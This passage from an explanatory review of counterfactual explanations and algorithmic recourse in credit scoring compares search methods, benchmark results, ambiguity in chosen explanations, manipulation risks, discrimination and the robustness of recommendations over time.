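Ustun and colleagues measure cost in percentiles of the population. One of their two cost functions uses the largest percentile shift in any single input. The other assigns a higher cost to changes near the top of the distribution. For example, moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income has about 6.6 times the cost of moving from the 50th to the 55th. This is probably closer to most people's experience than a scale in euros, but it assumes that a given shift is equally hard in every input unless an expert sets other weights.

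Unlike gradient search, this method can prove that no answer exists. Suppose the example applicant can raise their income by at most 600 euros and repay at most 2,000 euros of debt, and nothing else can change. These changes add 0.6 and 0.4 to the score, for a total of 1.0, but the applicant needs 1.2. A gradient search would find nothing, and the lender would not know whether an answer existed. The solver would prove that none does. If the applicant could repay 3,000 euros, the two changes would reach the cut-off exactly. In the researchers' experiments, the solver found the best answer or proved that there was none in less than 0.1 seconds.

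Such proofs can also reveal a problem with the model. In an experiment with data on 30,000 credit card customers, Ustun and colleagues varied a standard setting that makes a model use fewer inputs. Changing the setting had little effect on accuracy, but at some values it left some people with no way to get approved. The cause was an input that recorded whether a person had *ever* defaulted. The researchers suggest replacing it with an input for recent defaults, so that a default eventually stops counting.

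To produce several answers, the program forbids the combination of inputs it has just used and solves the problem again. One refused person in that dataset would have been accepted with either a latest payment of 790 dollars instead of zero or four months with a zero balance instead of one.

The method needs the model's weights, which lenders have for their own scorecards. The points for SCHUFA's newest score are public, so a consumer organisation could in principle write such a program itself, though it would have to guess the lender's cut-off.

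Exact search also works for boosted trees, though the problem is larger. The solver has to pick one end point, or leaf, from every tree so that their values add up to at least the cut-off. The leaves also have to be compatible, so the solver cannot combine a leaf for debts above 8,000 euros in one tree with a leaf for debts below 5,000 euros in another. It looks for the combination that meets both conditions with the smallest change to the applicant's record.

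*Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (2021) is an earlier paper on this approach. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) uses ten datasets to compare four kinds of exact method, including integer programming and constraint programming, which searches over finite lists of values. Its methods work on boosted trees and allow for fixed inputs and plausibility requirements.

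If its solver finishes, an exact method finds the nearest counterfactual or proves that none exists. *RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) warns that the computation often grows exponentially on large datasets or deep models. The lender must also give the solver the full structure of every tree, so it can't use the method on a model it can only query.

### Starting from an accepted applicant

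NICE, the method of Brughmans and colleagues, searches past records for the one nearest to the applicant's that the model accepts and classifies correctly, which in credit means the record of somebody who repaid. It then copies values from that record into the applicant's one at a time. At each step it tries every input on which the two records still differ and keeps the replacement that improves the result most. It stops as soon as the model accepts the applicant's record.

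Suppose the example applicant's nearest accepted neighbour earns 2,700 euros, owes 3,000 euros, has missed no payments and has been in the same job for six years. The neighbour's score is 0.7. Copying the neighbour's values would add 0.3 to the applicant's score for income, 0.6 for debt, 0.8 for missed payments and 0.2 for job tenure. The program first sets missed payments to zero, which raises the score from −1.2 to −0.4. It then copies the debt, which raises the score to 0.2. The explanation is "If you had missed no payments and owed 3,000 euros instead of 6,000, we would have approved the loan."

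This answer is correct, but a debt of 4,000 euros would have been enough. NICE did not find this figure because it uses only the neighbour's values. But it always finds an answer, because in the worst case it copies all of the neighbour's values, and the model accepts the neighbour. It needs only the model's inputs and outputs and a set of past records, so it works for boosted trees as well as neural networks.

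The guarantee may not hold when some inputs have to stay fixed. If the example applicant's missed payment cannot change, copying all the neighbour's other values leaves the score at −0.1, so the search fails. The lender could restrict the search to accepted neighbours with one missed payment, but if several inputs are fixed, the data may contain no accepted person who matches the applicant on all of them.

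Brughmans and colleagues offer versions of NICE that choose replacement values to make the fewest changes, stay closest to the original record or produce the most plausible counterfactual. They compared these versions with six other methods on 40 datasets and reported that NICE did better on all three properties. More plausible counterfactuals were generally further from the original record or changed more inputs.

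### Several answers at once

The nearest answer may be useless to a particular person. The example applicant might be unable to earn more but able to repay some debt, and the lender cannot know this. DiCE, the method of Mothilal and colleagues, therefore searches for a set of answers together. It minimises

average miss + λ₁ × average distance from the applicant − λ₂ × diversity

The diversity of two answers a distance D apart is 1 − (1 / (1 + D))². It is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 if D is 1, and about 0.94 if D is 3. Moving two similar answers apart therefore increases diversity much more than moving two very different answers further apart by the same distance. For larger sets, DiCE calculates the determinant of a table of pairwise similarities, which works the same way.

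DiCE also measures the gap between the model's output and the target differently. The squared term in the 2017 formula penalises an output above the target as much as one below it. Mothilal and colleagues use a penalty that falls to zero once the output is a fixed margin past the cut-off, so raising the suggested income beyond that point does not reduce the penalty further. After the search, DiCE resets small changes in numerical inputs to their original values as long as the model's decision remains an approval.

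The original version of DiCE uses gradient descent, so it needs a model with usable gradients and cannot guarantee an answer. Brughmans and colleagues list access to the model's internals as optional in the DiCE software. In the 2019 tests, which included loans from the American platform LendingClub, nearly all of DiCE's answers were valid. When DiCE generated ten answers per person on the LendingClub data, the numerical inputs in those answers were up to eleven times as diverse as those from simpler methods, but the answers were also further from the applicant's record.

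### Results on credit data

Ahmed and colleagues tested 27 methods under the same conditions, and the table shows five of them. One of their datasets covers credit default and has 20 encoded inputs, with age group and sex held fixed. FACE moves towards real records that the model accepts, CEMSP searches under explicit constraints, and CFVAE trains a neural network to generate realistic records. The last three columns show results when the credit model is a neural network, and the times are totals for a sample of up to 50 applicants.

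| Method | Success, linear model | Success, neural network | Inputs changed | Distance to real records | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 100% | 70% | 7.9 | 0.21 | 38 |
| DiCE | 100% | 100% | 7.8 | 0.32 | 349 |
| FACE | 86% | 90% | 6.4 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| CEMSP | 100% | 100% | 2.2 | 0.23 | 1.1 |
| CFVAE | 100% | 100% | 11.9 | 0.04 | 0.7 |

The 2017 method found an answer for everyone when the credit model was linear, but for only 70 percent when it was a neural network. It also changed about eight inputs, although its distance measure should favour few changes. Gradient steps probably leave many inputs slightly altered unless the program resets them afterwards. CFVAE produced the most realistic records, but an applicant could do little with a list of twelve changes. (One changed category can count as two inputs here, so the real numbers may be somewhat lower.)

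CEMSP looks like the best compromise in this table, but it did much worse on another credit dataset, the German credit data. In that test, each method had to produce up to five answers per person. CEMSP succeeded for 38 percent of applicants with a linear model and 74 percent with a neural network, while DiCE succeeded for all of them. A faster method, which picks diverse records from the data, took about one second compared with 438 seconds for DiCE, but its answers were only about a quarter as far apart as DiCE's.

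Ahmed and colleagues consider run times of hundreds of seconds a serious obstacle for a website that must explain a refusal immediately. DiCE's 349 seconds works out at about seven seconds per person if the sample was full, which is slow for a web page but not a problem for a letter.

Training a generator in advance can make counterfactuals faster to compute. *PAR* (2026) does this, and in tests that included two credit datasets, it was often more than ten times as fast as methods that start a new search for each applicant. Its counterfactuals were plausible, but they tended to be further from the applicant's original data and to change more inputs.

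Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, compared 14 methods on 18 datasets, several of them about credit, and found that none was best on every measure. The 2017 method produced some of the nearest counterfactuals, but these could be unlike real records. Computation times ranged from under a second to more than 470 seconds. Furman and colleagues also count DiCE among the methods that change the fewest inputs, whereas in the table above CEMSP changes far fewer than DiCE. The two benchmarks use different software and data and compare different sets of methods, and Ahmed and colleagues left most settings at their published defaults. A lender therefore cannot choose a method just by taking the top one in a published ranking.

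The benchmarks also omit gradient-boosted trees, the models for which lenders most need evidence. Furman and colleagues averaged their results over logistic regression and a simple neural network. Ahmed and colleagues used linear models and neural networks, plus a random forest for methods designed for trees. A bank with a boosted model would therefore have to run its own tests. Exact tree search and NICE are sensible methods to test, since neither depends on gradients.

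## Why one refusal has many counterfactual explanations

An applicant who falls short of a cut-off can usually reach it in several ways, and each gives a correct counterfactual explanation. A search algorithm normally returns the one nearest to the applicant's record. Because the lender decides how to measure nearness, it also decides, perhaps without meaning to, which explanation the applicant receives.

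### Three answers at the same distance

Suppose the lender divides each change by the input's typical spread and adds up the results, as in the 2017 formula. It uses spreads of 800 euros for monthly income, 4,000 euros for debt and 1 for missed payments, and it keeps job tenure fixed. For the example applicant, three answers then tie at a distance of 1.5:

- an income of 3,600 euros instead of 2,400 (1.2 / 0.8);
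- no debt instead of 6,000 euros (6 / 4);
- no missed payments, and a debt of 4,000 euros instead of 6,000 (1 / 1 + 2 / 4).

Each answer adds exactly 1.2 to the score. Combinations of changes can be equally close, because one unit of distance changes the score by 0.8 points for all three inputs. For example, combining 600 euros more income with 3,000 euros less debt also gives a distance of 1.5.

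A small change to the measure breaks the tie:

| Measure | Higher income | No debt | No missed payments, less debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original spreads | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Income spread of 1,000 euros | **1.2** | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Debt spread of 5,000 euros | 1.5 | **1.2** | 1.4 |
| Original spreads, largest single change only | 1.5 | 1.5 | **1.0** |

Each of the three answers ranks first under one of these measures, and none of the measures is unreasonable. A lender whose applicants have more varied incomes would get the result in the second row. The measure in the last row resembles one of the two cost functions of Ustun and colleagues.

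Having many explanations is not necessarily a defect. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) responds to critics who prefer methods such as SHAP because these converge on a single result. It argues that the simplicity of a single result is no advantage if that result explains the decision badly. Wachter and colleagues also accepted from the start that one decision has several counterfactuals. The harder problem is that the lender chooses among them, and the applicant usually sees only the one chosen.

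### The argument about hidden assumptions

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that counterfactual explanations are much more subjective than they look. They also apply this criticism to the lists of reasons that US lenders send to refused applicants.

One assumption is that a change in an input corresponds to something a person can do. The example applicant might find a new job that pays 3,600 euros. But changing jobs resets job tenure from four years to zero, which takes 0.4 off the score, so the lender would refuse again unless the new job paid 4,000 euros. The explanation was correct, but it did not mention that the applicant had to stay in the same job, or even that job tenure counted.

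Waiting can also change several inputs at once. After a year without further missed payments, the old one drops out of the 12-month window and job tenure rises to five years. The score is then −0.3, and 300 euros of extra income would be enough. The applicant will hear about this option only if the lender classes missed payments as changeable. Nobody can undo a missed payment, but this one stops counting after a year, so either classification is defensible.

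Another assumption is that the spread of the data reflects how much effort a change takes. Barocas and colleagues imagine a lender whose data equate 5,000 dollars of annual income with one year in a job, and a competitor whose data equate 10,000 dollars with one year. The two lenders could give the same person different advice, and neither figure measures how hard the changes are for that person. Changes also have effects outside credit. Someone who needs a new employer's health insurance will not stay in the old job to improve a credit score, while a higher income is worth having anyway.

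A lender's decision is also rarely a simple yes or no, because loans come with interest rates. The lender has to decide which rate the explanation should aim for, and it could choose the one that earns it the most. An applicant who learns how to qualify for an expensive loan may learn nothing about how to qualify for a cheaper one. Finally, in some models, a change that first raises an applicant's score can lower it if taken further. If a model scores people with two to four years in a job above those with five or more, an applicant who waits too long can pass the favoured range.

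Barocas and colleagues present an argument without measurements, so they do not show how often lenders misuse this freedom. Later algorithms deal with some of the problems, for example by letting the lender link inputs, but they cannot determine which changes suit a particular person.

### Different methods, different answers

The choice of algorithm adds more variation. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes one refused applicant from the Australian Credit dataset for whom different algorithms proposed different changes. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) reports that even very similar methods can produce significantly different counterfactuals. Some disagreement is expected because methods are designed for different goals, such as making few changes or producing realistic records.

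The same method can also give different explanations for the same refusal. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) used a version of DiCE that replaces randomly chosen inputs with values from other people's records. It tries one replacement first, then more, and stops at the first record that the model accepts. The explanation therefore depends on the seed, the number that starts the computer's random choices. A lender that disliked one explanation could run the program again with a different seed to look for another.

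### Equally accurate models

A lender can usually choose among several models that predict about equally well, and these can also lead to different explanations. Suppose a second formula gives income a weight of 0.75 instead of 1.0 and has a constant of −1.4 instead of −2.0. The example applicant still scores −1.2, but now needs an income of 4,000 euros instead of 3,600.

*Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) measured how much this matters on the German Credit data. The experiment used 24 linear models of similar accuracy and people whom at least half of the models refused. Each person could change their data by a total distance of 2, the same as moving one input by two standard deviations, but some inputs stayed fixed.

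| Requirement | Success within the limit |
|---|---|
| One model accepts the person (average over the models) | 92.5% |
| Every model accepts the person, with a separate answer for each | 64.4% |
| Every model accepts the same answer | 57.2% |

Most of the drop comes from people who had no answer within the limit for at least one model. Requiring a common answer accounted for only another 7 points. With neural networks, between 46 and 67 percent of people had a common answer. The figure is a range because the solver could not settle every case. When Jabbari raised the limit to 5, the algorithm found a common answer for 99.7 percent of people with the linear models and for everyone with the neural networks. A common answer therefore usually exists, but it can require much larger changes.

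An explanation of the model the lender used is still correct. But the experiment suggests that an applicant's options depend partly on the lender's choice between almost equally accurate models.

### Picking the convenient answer

Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if another available explanation ranks higher under the lender's own selection rule. In their example, a 30-year-old woman has a temporary job and an income of 25,000 euros, and her lender prefers explanations with the fewest changes. The highest-ranked of the five available explanations changes two inputs, raising her income to 28,000 euros and changing her gender to male.

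A lender that wants to avoid mentioning gender can look at the five explanations and then adopt a different rule for choosing among them. Under a standard distance measure, the closest explanation is an income of 26,000 euros, a permanent job and an age of 31, at a distance of 1.025. The explanation that mentions gender is second, at 1.044. An auditor who sees only the new rule would see nothing wrong.

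They also tested whether an auditor with full access to the stated procedure would notice. The company secretly avoided explanations that changed sex, relationship or marital status, and claimed to choose the explanation with the fewest changes. An auditor who checked ten cases found nothing wrong, but checking 100 exposed eight in which a better explanation had been available. When the company claimed to minimise distance instead, ten cases were enough to expose it, because explanations rarely tie on distance.

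Auditors who know less about the procedure have a much harder task. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs with different seeds. In each pair, one run could change every input and the other could not change sensitive ones. The restricted run changed fewer inputs on average in 25 pairs, so an auditor could not recognise the restricted explanations by their quality. These tests used census data and one family of methods, so the figures may not apply to a bank, but the difficulty arises wherever many explanations are nearly equal.

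### Models built to mislead

A lender could also tamper with the model itself. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks that seemed to treat two groups equally when an auditor compared the average distance to approval, even though one group could get approved with much smaller changes.

The trick works because gradient search tends to get stuck. Slack and colleagues trained the model so that a search starting from a person's real record ended at a distant counterfactual, while a search starting from a slightly altered record found a near one. In their illustration, the alteration adds half a year to a man's age. The lender can make this alteration for the favoured group, and an auditor who does not know about it sees only the distant counterfactuals.

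On the German Credit data with DiCE, the average distance to a counterfactual was 6.31 for women and 6.81 for men, so the model looked slightly better for women. After the secret alteration, the distance for men fell to 3.38. The manipulated model was 71.2 percent accurate and an ordinary one 71.1 percent, so accuracy did not reveal the manipulation. The effect was larger on data about crime in US communities, where the search method of Wachter and colleagues found counterfactuals up to 20 times closer after the alteration.

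Slack and colleagues found three partial defences. Adding random noise to the record before the search reduced the advantage on the crime data to 1.2 times, although the model in that test was also less accurate. Searching over fewer inputs and using a smaller model also helped, but the smaller model lowered accuracy from about 80 to 72 percent. Exact search should be a stronger defence because it does not get stuck in local minima, and the manipulation should not work on an additive scorecard for the same reason.

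This kind of fraud takes skill and intent, and Slack and colleagues tested it only on neural networks. Running a search several times and keeping the most convenient answer is far easier, so it is probably the more realistic risk for credit applicants.

### Can a counterfactual reveal discrimination?

A counterfactual can expose discrimination if changing only a protected trait, such as sex or ethnic origin, would have reversed the refusal. But suppose the example applicant is a woman, and the lender's formula has a constant of −2.0 for women and −1.6 for men. A man with the same record would score −0.8, so the lender would refuse him too. The statement "If you had been a man, we would have approved the loan" is therefore false, even though the formula discriminates.

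The woman needs an income of 3,600 euros, while the man needs only 3,200. Her explanation gives the correct figure for her but doesn't include his. She would have to see both figures, or both scores, to discover the difference.

Lenders have a good reason to exclude sex from the search for counterfactuals, but doing so removes evidence of discrimination, so an applicant may never find out that sex alone decided her case. Barocas and colleagues warn that explanations which favour easy changes could conceal that a refusal depended largely on race, and lead people to believe that the result had been within their control. A lender that follows the usual advice on actionable explanations can therefore hide discrimination without intending to.

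People may also read too much into what an explanation leaves out. Keane and colleagues cite Lakkaraju and Bastani's finding that explanations that omit traits such as gender and race can mislead people into trusting a model more. That finding concerned factual explanations, but there is little reason to expect counterfactual ones to be less misleading.

Proxies, which are inputs that stand in for a protected trait, are even harder to detect. If a model does not use ethnic origin, changing it in the record has no effect. But the model might use time at the current address, which could put recent immigrants at a disadvantage. One of them might learn from an explanation that a longer time at their address would have led to approval, but they would need data on many other people to show that this input affects immigrants more than others.

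Comparing groups can supply this kind of evidence. On the Give Me Some Credit data, Jabbari's algorithm looked for answers that all 24 linear models would accept. Its success rates for people under 40 and for older people differed by 36.7 percentage points at a limit of 5, and by 19.6 points at a limit of 10. Such gaps do not prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in default risk and many of Jabbari's estimates of these gaps are imprecise.

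Attempts to make counterfactual explanations more reliable can widen gaps between groups. In *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) ran 7,020 experiments on 39 datasets with three algorithms that look for explanations likely to remain valid when the model changes. The explanations that remained valid more often tended to lie where people with good outcomes dominate the data, which usually means closer to how the majority behaves. In most settings, they also came with larger differences in burden between groups. Ganesh and colleagues would prefer lenders to share the work of keeping explanations valid by choosing, from several equally good new models, the one under which the most earlier explanations still hold.

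Because one refusal can have many counterfactual explanations, a single explanation from the lender is weak evidence that no discrimination took place. A better test for direct discrimination would be to submit the same record twice, changing only the protected trait, and compare the scores, not just the decisions. Someone other than the lender should probably run this test.

### Remedies and their costs

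The simplest remedy is to give several different answers. *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) describes this as a way to allow for needs the lender cannot observe. But anyone who knew that the formula was additive could work out from the three answers at a distance of 1.5 that 1,000 euros of income counted as much as 5,000 euros of debt. Barocas and colleagues expect lenders that worry about copying or gaming to resist this much disclosure. The lender would still decide which answers to include, and could leave sex out of all of them.

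A lender could instead collect counterfactuals from several algorithms and select one by several criteria, as *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals* (2024) proposes. According to *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, counterfactuals selected this way were competitive with those of the best single methods. This approach makes the explanation less dependent on one algorithm, but the lender must choose and weight the criteria.

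Publishing the selection rule would limit that freedom. Barocas and colleagues consider disclosure of the method the absolute minimum. Hinns and colleagues also want lenders to disclose every setting and random seed, and sectors such as banking to agree on shared distance measures, permitted changes and methods. If each lender wrote its own rule, an auditor could reproduce an explanation and still not know how many other rules the lender had tried first. A common standard would stop a lender from changing its rule after seeing the explanations it produced, but it would suit some applicants badly because their circumstances differ.

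Explanations fit applicants' circumstances best when applicants choose them. They could try out changes in an interactive tool, or tell the lender in advance what they cannot change. However, a tool without limits would let people reconstruct much of the model, and answers to questions about health or family plans would give the lender private information. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox, since the lender has to intrude further into people's lives to respect their autonomy. Deleting the answers after each session would reduce the privacy problem but not the risk that someone copies the model.

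Barocas and colleagues also suggest exploring a legal duty to explain decisions in the applicant's best interests, similar to a lawyer's duty to a client. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* notes that a choice of explanations can be beneficial when both sides have the same goal. Lenders and applicants only partly share a goal. Both gain when a loan is repaid, but a lender may profit from a higher interest rate and does not want to reveal that sex affected the score. A legal duty would address this conflict directly. Lenders would have to keep records of the explanations they rejected, because a court would need them to enforce the duty.

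## Whether following the explanation leads to approval

"If you had owed nothing, we would have approved the loan" is about a decision the lender has already made. It is true if the model would have accepted the altered record on that day, whatever happens later. An applicant who repays the debt and applies again has probably read it as a promise about the next decision. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) distinguishes contrastive explanations, which are statements about the past decision, from consequential recommendations, which are sets of actions that would lead to a better result. In one of its examples of a recommendation, a bank tells a homeowner that it could approve his loan if he extended his mortgage from 10 to 20 years.

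### A new job, a new model and another year

If the example applicant takes a new job at the 3,600 euros named in the explanation, the lender refuses again, because the loss of job tenure leaves the score at −0.4. Barocas and colleagues point out that an applicant who waits for a pay rise from the present employer gains job tenure instead.

Suppose the applicant repays the whole debt instead, but the lender has meanwhile refitted its model, which moved the constant from −2.0 to −2.1. The score is now −2.1 + 2.4 − 0 − 0.8 + 0.4 = −0.1. The applicant has repaid 6,000 euros and is still 100 euros of monthly income short of approval.

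Over time, the changes given in the explanation can also become larger than necessary. After a year without further missed payments, the example applicant's score is −0.3 with income and debt unchanged, so repaying 1,500 euros is enough. An applicant who spent that year saving to clear the whole debt has repaid 4,500 euros more than the lender required. Similarly, the new job at 3,600 euros gives a score of 0.5 by then, and a job paying 3,100 euros would have been enough.

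### Working out what an action changes

Causal recourse, a method that Karimi and colleagues developed, searches for actions instead of altered records. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, state the problem it solves as follows:

minimise c(x, a) subject to P(approval | x, do(a)) ≥ t

- x is the applicant's record.
- a is an action, such as taking a new job.
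- c is the cost or effort of the change.
- do(a) means that the applicant carries out the action and its effects on other inputs follow.
- t is the probability of approval that the recommendation has to reach.

To calculate this probability, the lender needs a structural causal model, which has an equation for how each input depends on other inputs and on unobserved factors. For the example applicant, taking a new job that pays w thousand euros sets income to w and job tenure to 0. The score becomes w − 4.0, so the program recommends a job that pays 4,000 euros.

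The side effects of following an explanation are often hard to predict. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) gives the example of a lender that approves people whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1 unit. An applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 seems to need another 0.5 of income. But people who earn more tend to spend more. If spending rises by α for each extra unit of income, the applicant's income must rise by 0.5 / (1 − α). An applicant who spends half of any extra income needs a rise of 1.0, twice what the counterfactual suggests. An applicant who spends all of it can't qualify by earning more.

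The lender's data may show that income and spending rise together, but not whether one causes the other. Causal recourse has two versions. One gives individual estimates but requires all the equations describing how the inputs affect one another. The other requires only a diagram of which inputs affect which, but uses average effects that may not fit the applicant. Plečko and colleagues consider full knowledge of the equations unrealistic in most practical applications.

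Unobserved conditions can change between a borrower's first and second applications. For example, a borrower with unchanged habits may have lost some overtime pay. Earlier causal methods assume that these conditions stay exactly the same, so they can make a recommendation look more certain to lead to approval than it is.

### Adding a safety margin

The nearest counterfactual is fragile because the search selects a record that only just qualifies for approval. In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) prove that recommendations requiring smaller changes are more likely to fail after a model update, provided that updates shift the boundary randomly, with an average shift of zero. An income of 3,600 euros puts the example applicant exactly at the cut-off, so any fall in the constant leads to another refusal.

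One answer is to aim further past the cut-off. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, do this with a method called ROAR, which looks for the altered record x′ that minimises

max over δ in Δ of ℓ(f_δ(x′), approval) + λ c(x, x′)

Here Δ is the set of changes to the model that the lender considers plausible, and f_δ is the model after change δ. The penalty ℓ is large when that model is far from approving x′, and λ sets the weight given to the applicant's cost. The program finds the change that gives the current recommendation the largest penalty, adjusts the recommendation to withstand it, and repeats both steps until the recommendation stops changing.

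Suppose the weight of income could end up anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1. The worst case for the example applicant is 0.9, where the income needed is 3.6 / 0.9 = 4.0, so the lender would recommend 4,000 euros instead of 3,600. If the weight stays at 1.0, an applicant who follows this recommendation will have raised their monthly income by 400 euros more than necessary.

Applicants may also carry out a recommendation imperfectly. *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) lists tolerance of such variations among the main kinds of robustness that researchers want. If the new salary is 3,550 euros instead of 3,600, the score is −0.05. The lender can guard against this by considering the worst record instead of the worst model. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, give a related formula for uncertainty about the applicant's data:

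minimise the expected cost of a, subject to: expected output ≥ 1/2 for every record in B(x, ε)

The set B(x, ε) contains the records that disturbances of size ε or less could produce from x, and the cut-off for approval is an output of 1/2. If the example applicant's income might turn out 100 euros lower than planned and their debt 500 euros higher, the score could drop by 0.2, so the lender should recommend an income of 3,800 euros.

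### How often recommendations fail after retraining

The German Credit data, a standard set of about 1,000 loan applicants, have an original version and a version with coding errors corrected. Rawal and colleagues trained a model on each version, then used the first model to generate recommendations and tested them on the second. Between 0 and 100 percent of the recommendations failed to lead to approval, depending on the type of model and the method used to search for recommendations.

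For boosted trees, the failure rate was 8 percent with Ustun and colleagues' method, 24 percent with Wachter and colleagues' method, and 12.5 percent with causal recourse. For random forests, which average the results of many trees, the rates were 35, 37 and 96 percent respectively. Taking causes into account therefore did not protect against retraining.

Upadhyay and colleagues used the same two versions of the German data, and also records of 2,102 loans to small businesses in California between 1989 and 2012, in which conditions changed over time. These are their results for logistic regression:

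| Method | German data: still valid | Cost | Business loans: still valid | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 54% | 1.02 | 31% | 3.57 |
| Ustun and colleagues | 53% | 0.85 | 16% | 1.50 |
| ROAR | 94% | 3.13 | 98% | 3.14 |
| Causal recourse | 93% | 4.73 | – | – |
| ROAR with causal recourse | 100% | 6.77 | – | – |

The total change is the sum of the changes to all inputs, with numerical inputs measured in standard deviations. On the German data, ROAR required about three times as much change as the 2017 method. On the business loans, it required slightly less than the 2017 method, but only because that method produced larger changes than necessary there. ROAR required twice as much change on those loans as the method of Ustun and colleagues, which produced much smaller changes than the 2017 method.

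The results were weaker when the credit model was a neural network, for which ROAR uses a linear approximation. On the German data, 72 percent of ROAR's recommendations were valid under the new model and only 78 percent under the original model, probably because the approximation was inaccurate.

These failure rates are hard to apply to a real bank. Using logistic regression and the 2017 method on the German data, Rawal and colleagues found that 4 percent of recommendations failed, while Upadhyay and colleagues found 46 percent. The two papers share an author, so even similar researchers can get very different rates, evidently because the details of the set-up matter a great deal. Correcting coding errors is also an unusual reason for a model to change, since lenders mostly refit models to data on newer borrowers. A lender could get much better evidence by testing its past counterfactuals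 on each new model before using it.

### When the model stays the same but conditions change

A recommendation can fail even if the lender never changes the model, because incomes and expenses follow trends that the applicant does not control. De Toni and colleagues added a simulated trend to a loan dataset and tested six versions of existing methods, all designed to tolerate some error. At the start, the methods' recommendations worked for 78 to 92 percent of people. The range fell to 39 to 65 percent after ten time steps and to 7 to 39 percent after 50.

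The paper's method forecasts many possible future versions of the applicant and looks for an action that works even for the least favourable one. Its success rate started at 82 percent and was still 72 percent after 50 steps, though results varied widely between runs. It recommended changing income, the input that had a trend, which the other methods tended not to recommend changing. The trend lowered success rates much less in a second dataset, where most existing methods stayed above 75 percent.

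De Toni and colleagues also prove that some trend will eventually make any fixed safety margin too small. Issuing a new explanation when the applicant returns does not fully solve the problem, because the new action also takes time. The evidence comes from simulations because no public dataset follows the same people through repeated loan applications. Banks have such records but rarely share them.

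### Better scores and better borrowers

Some changes raise a score without making the applicant more likely to repay. Suppose the example applicant borrows 6,000 euros from a relative and clears the recorded debt. The score rises to 0 and the lender approves the loan, although the applicant owes as much as before.

If many people did this, recorded debt would predict repayment less well, and the next model would give it less weight. Suppose the weight shrinks from −0.2 to −0.1 and the constant falls to −2.6, so that somebody who owes 6,000 euros scores the same as before. The example applicant with no recorded debt would then score −2.6 + 2.4 − 0 − 0.8 + 0.4 = −0.6, and the lender would refuse even an applicant who had honestly followed the explanation by repaying the debt.

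König and colleagues call recourse "performative" because the recommendations change the data from which the next model learns. They recommend improvement-focused recourse, which has a different condition:

minimise c(x, a) subject to P(repayment | x, do(a)) ≥ t

The condition is about whether the applicant will repay, not whether the current model will approve them. The program therefore recommends changing things that affect repayment, such as the applicant's actual debts, and not inputs that are only signs of a reliable borrower. If the model is accurate, it will usually approve people who have become more likely to repay.

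König and colleagues refitted models on data in which a third of the people had followed recommendations. With data on college admissions, these people's acceptance rate fell by nearly 80 percent if they had used ordinary counterfactuals or causal recourse. With improvement-focused recourse, it did not fall in any test. The set-up favoured this method, because the researchers had made signs easier to change than causes to bring out the difference. Apart from the admissions data, the tests used synthetic data, so the size of the effect in lending is unknown.

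Real improvement does not guarantee approval either. In an example about hiring, an employer advises rejected applicants to get a degree, and they do. On average they have less drive than other graduates, but the model cannot observe drive directly. Once they make up 20 percent of the training data, the refitted model rejects everyone with their profile.

Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, include this feedback when they design the model. In their equations, an action a changes the applicant's inputs by Gₓᵀa and the true outcome, such as the ability to repay, by G_yᵀa. The matrix Gₓ and the vector G_y contain the causal effects. The recommended action is the one that maximises the new score minus the cost of acting:

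a* = (κ/2) C⁻¹ Gₓ w

The model's weights are w, C describes how hard each change is to make, and κ sets how strongly people respond. People thus put most effort into inputs that are easy to change and have a large effect on the score. The lender repeatedly refits the model to the resulting data until the weights stop changing, which Avasarala and colleagues prove will happen if people's responses are weak enough. In tests that included real credit data, taking causal effects into account gave people less reason to manipulate inputs that do not affect repayment.

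A lender may find it difficult to estimate these effects because it observes repayment only among people it lent to, while the recommendations go to people it refused. A recommendation limited to causes of repayment can also be a poor explanation. For example, recent inquiries about credit cards lower SCHUFA's newest score. If they caused the refusal, the lender should say so, even though avoiding inquiries for a year does not make anyone better able to repay. The lender would be clearer if it gave the reason for the refusal and the advice for next time separately.

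### When only some applicants can succeed

Applicants who follow the explanation can also be refused because others have raised their scores too. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) keeps the scoring model fixed but assumes that the lender approves only a set share of applicants, normally the top 40 percent. If many refused applicants raise their scores to the old cut-off, more people reach it than the lender can accept, so the cut-off rises.

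In tests on several datasets, including German Credit and Give Me Some Credit, applicants who aimed for the old cut-off put in effort but barely improved their chances. Higher targets worked better but required larger changes. On German Credit, 31 percent of refused applicants were accepted when all of them followed the recommendations of an algorithm that set personal targets, and 21 percent when half did. There were places for only 40 percent of applicants, so at most two thirds of those refused could succeed, each taking another applicant's place.

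This assumption fits a subsidised loan scheme with a fixed budget better than an ordinary bank. A bank that sets its cut-off by the risk it is willing to take can approve every applicant who meets it, as long as it has the funds. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, 2025) also studies competition for limited places, and trains an algorithm to give recommendations that remain valid for a set period. Its tests are also simulations.

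### Should lenders have to honour an earlier explanation?

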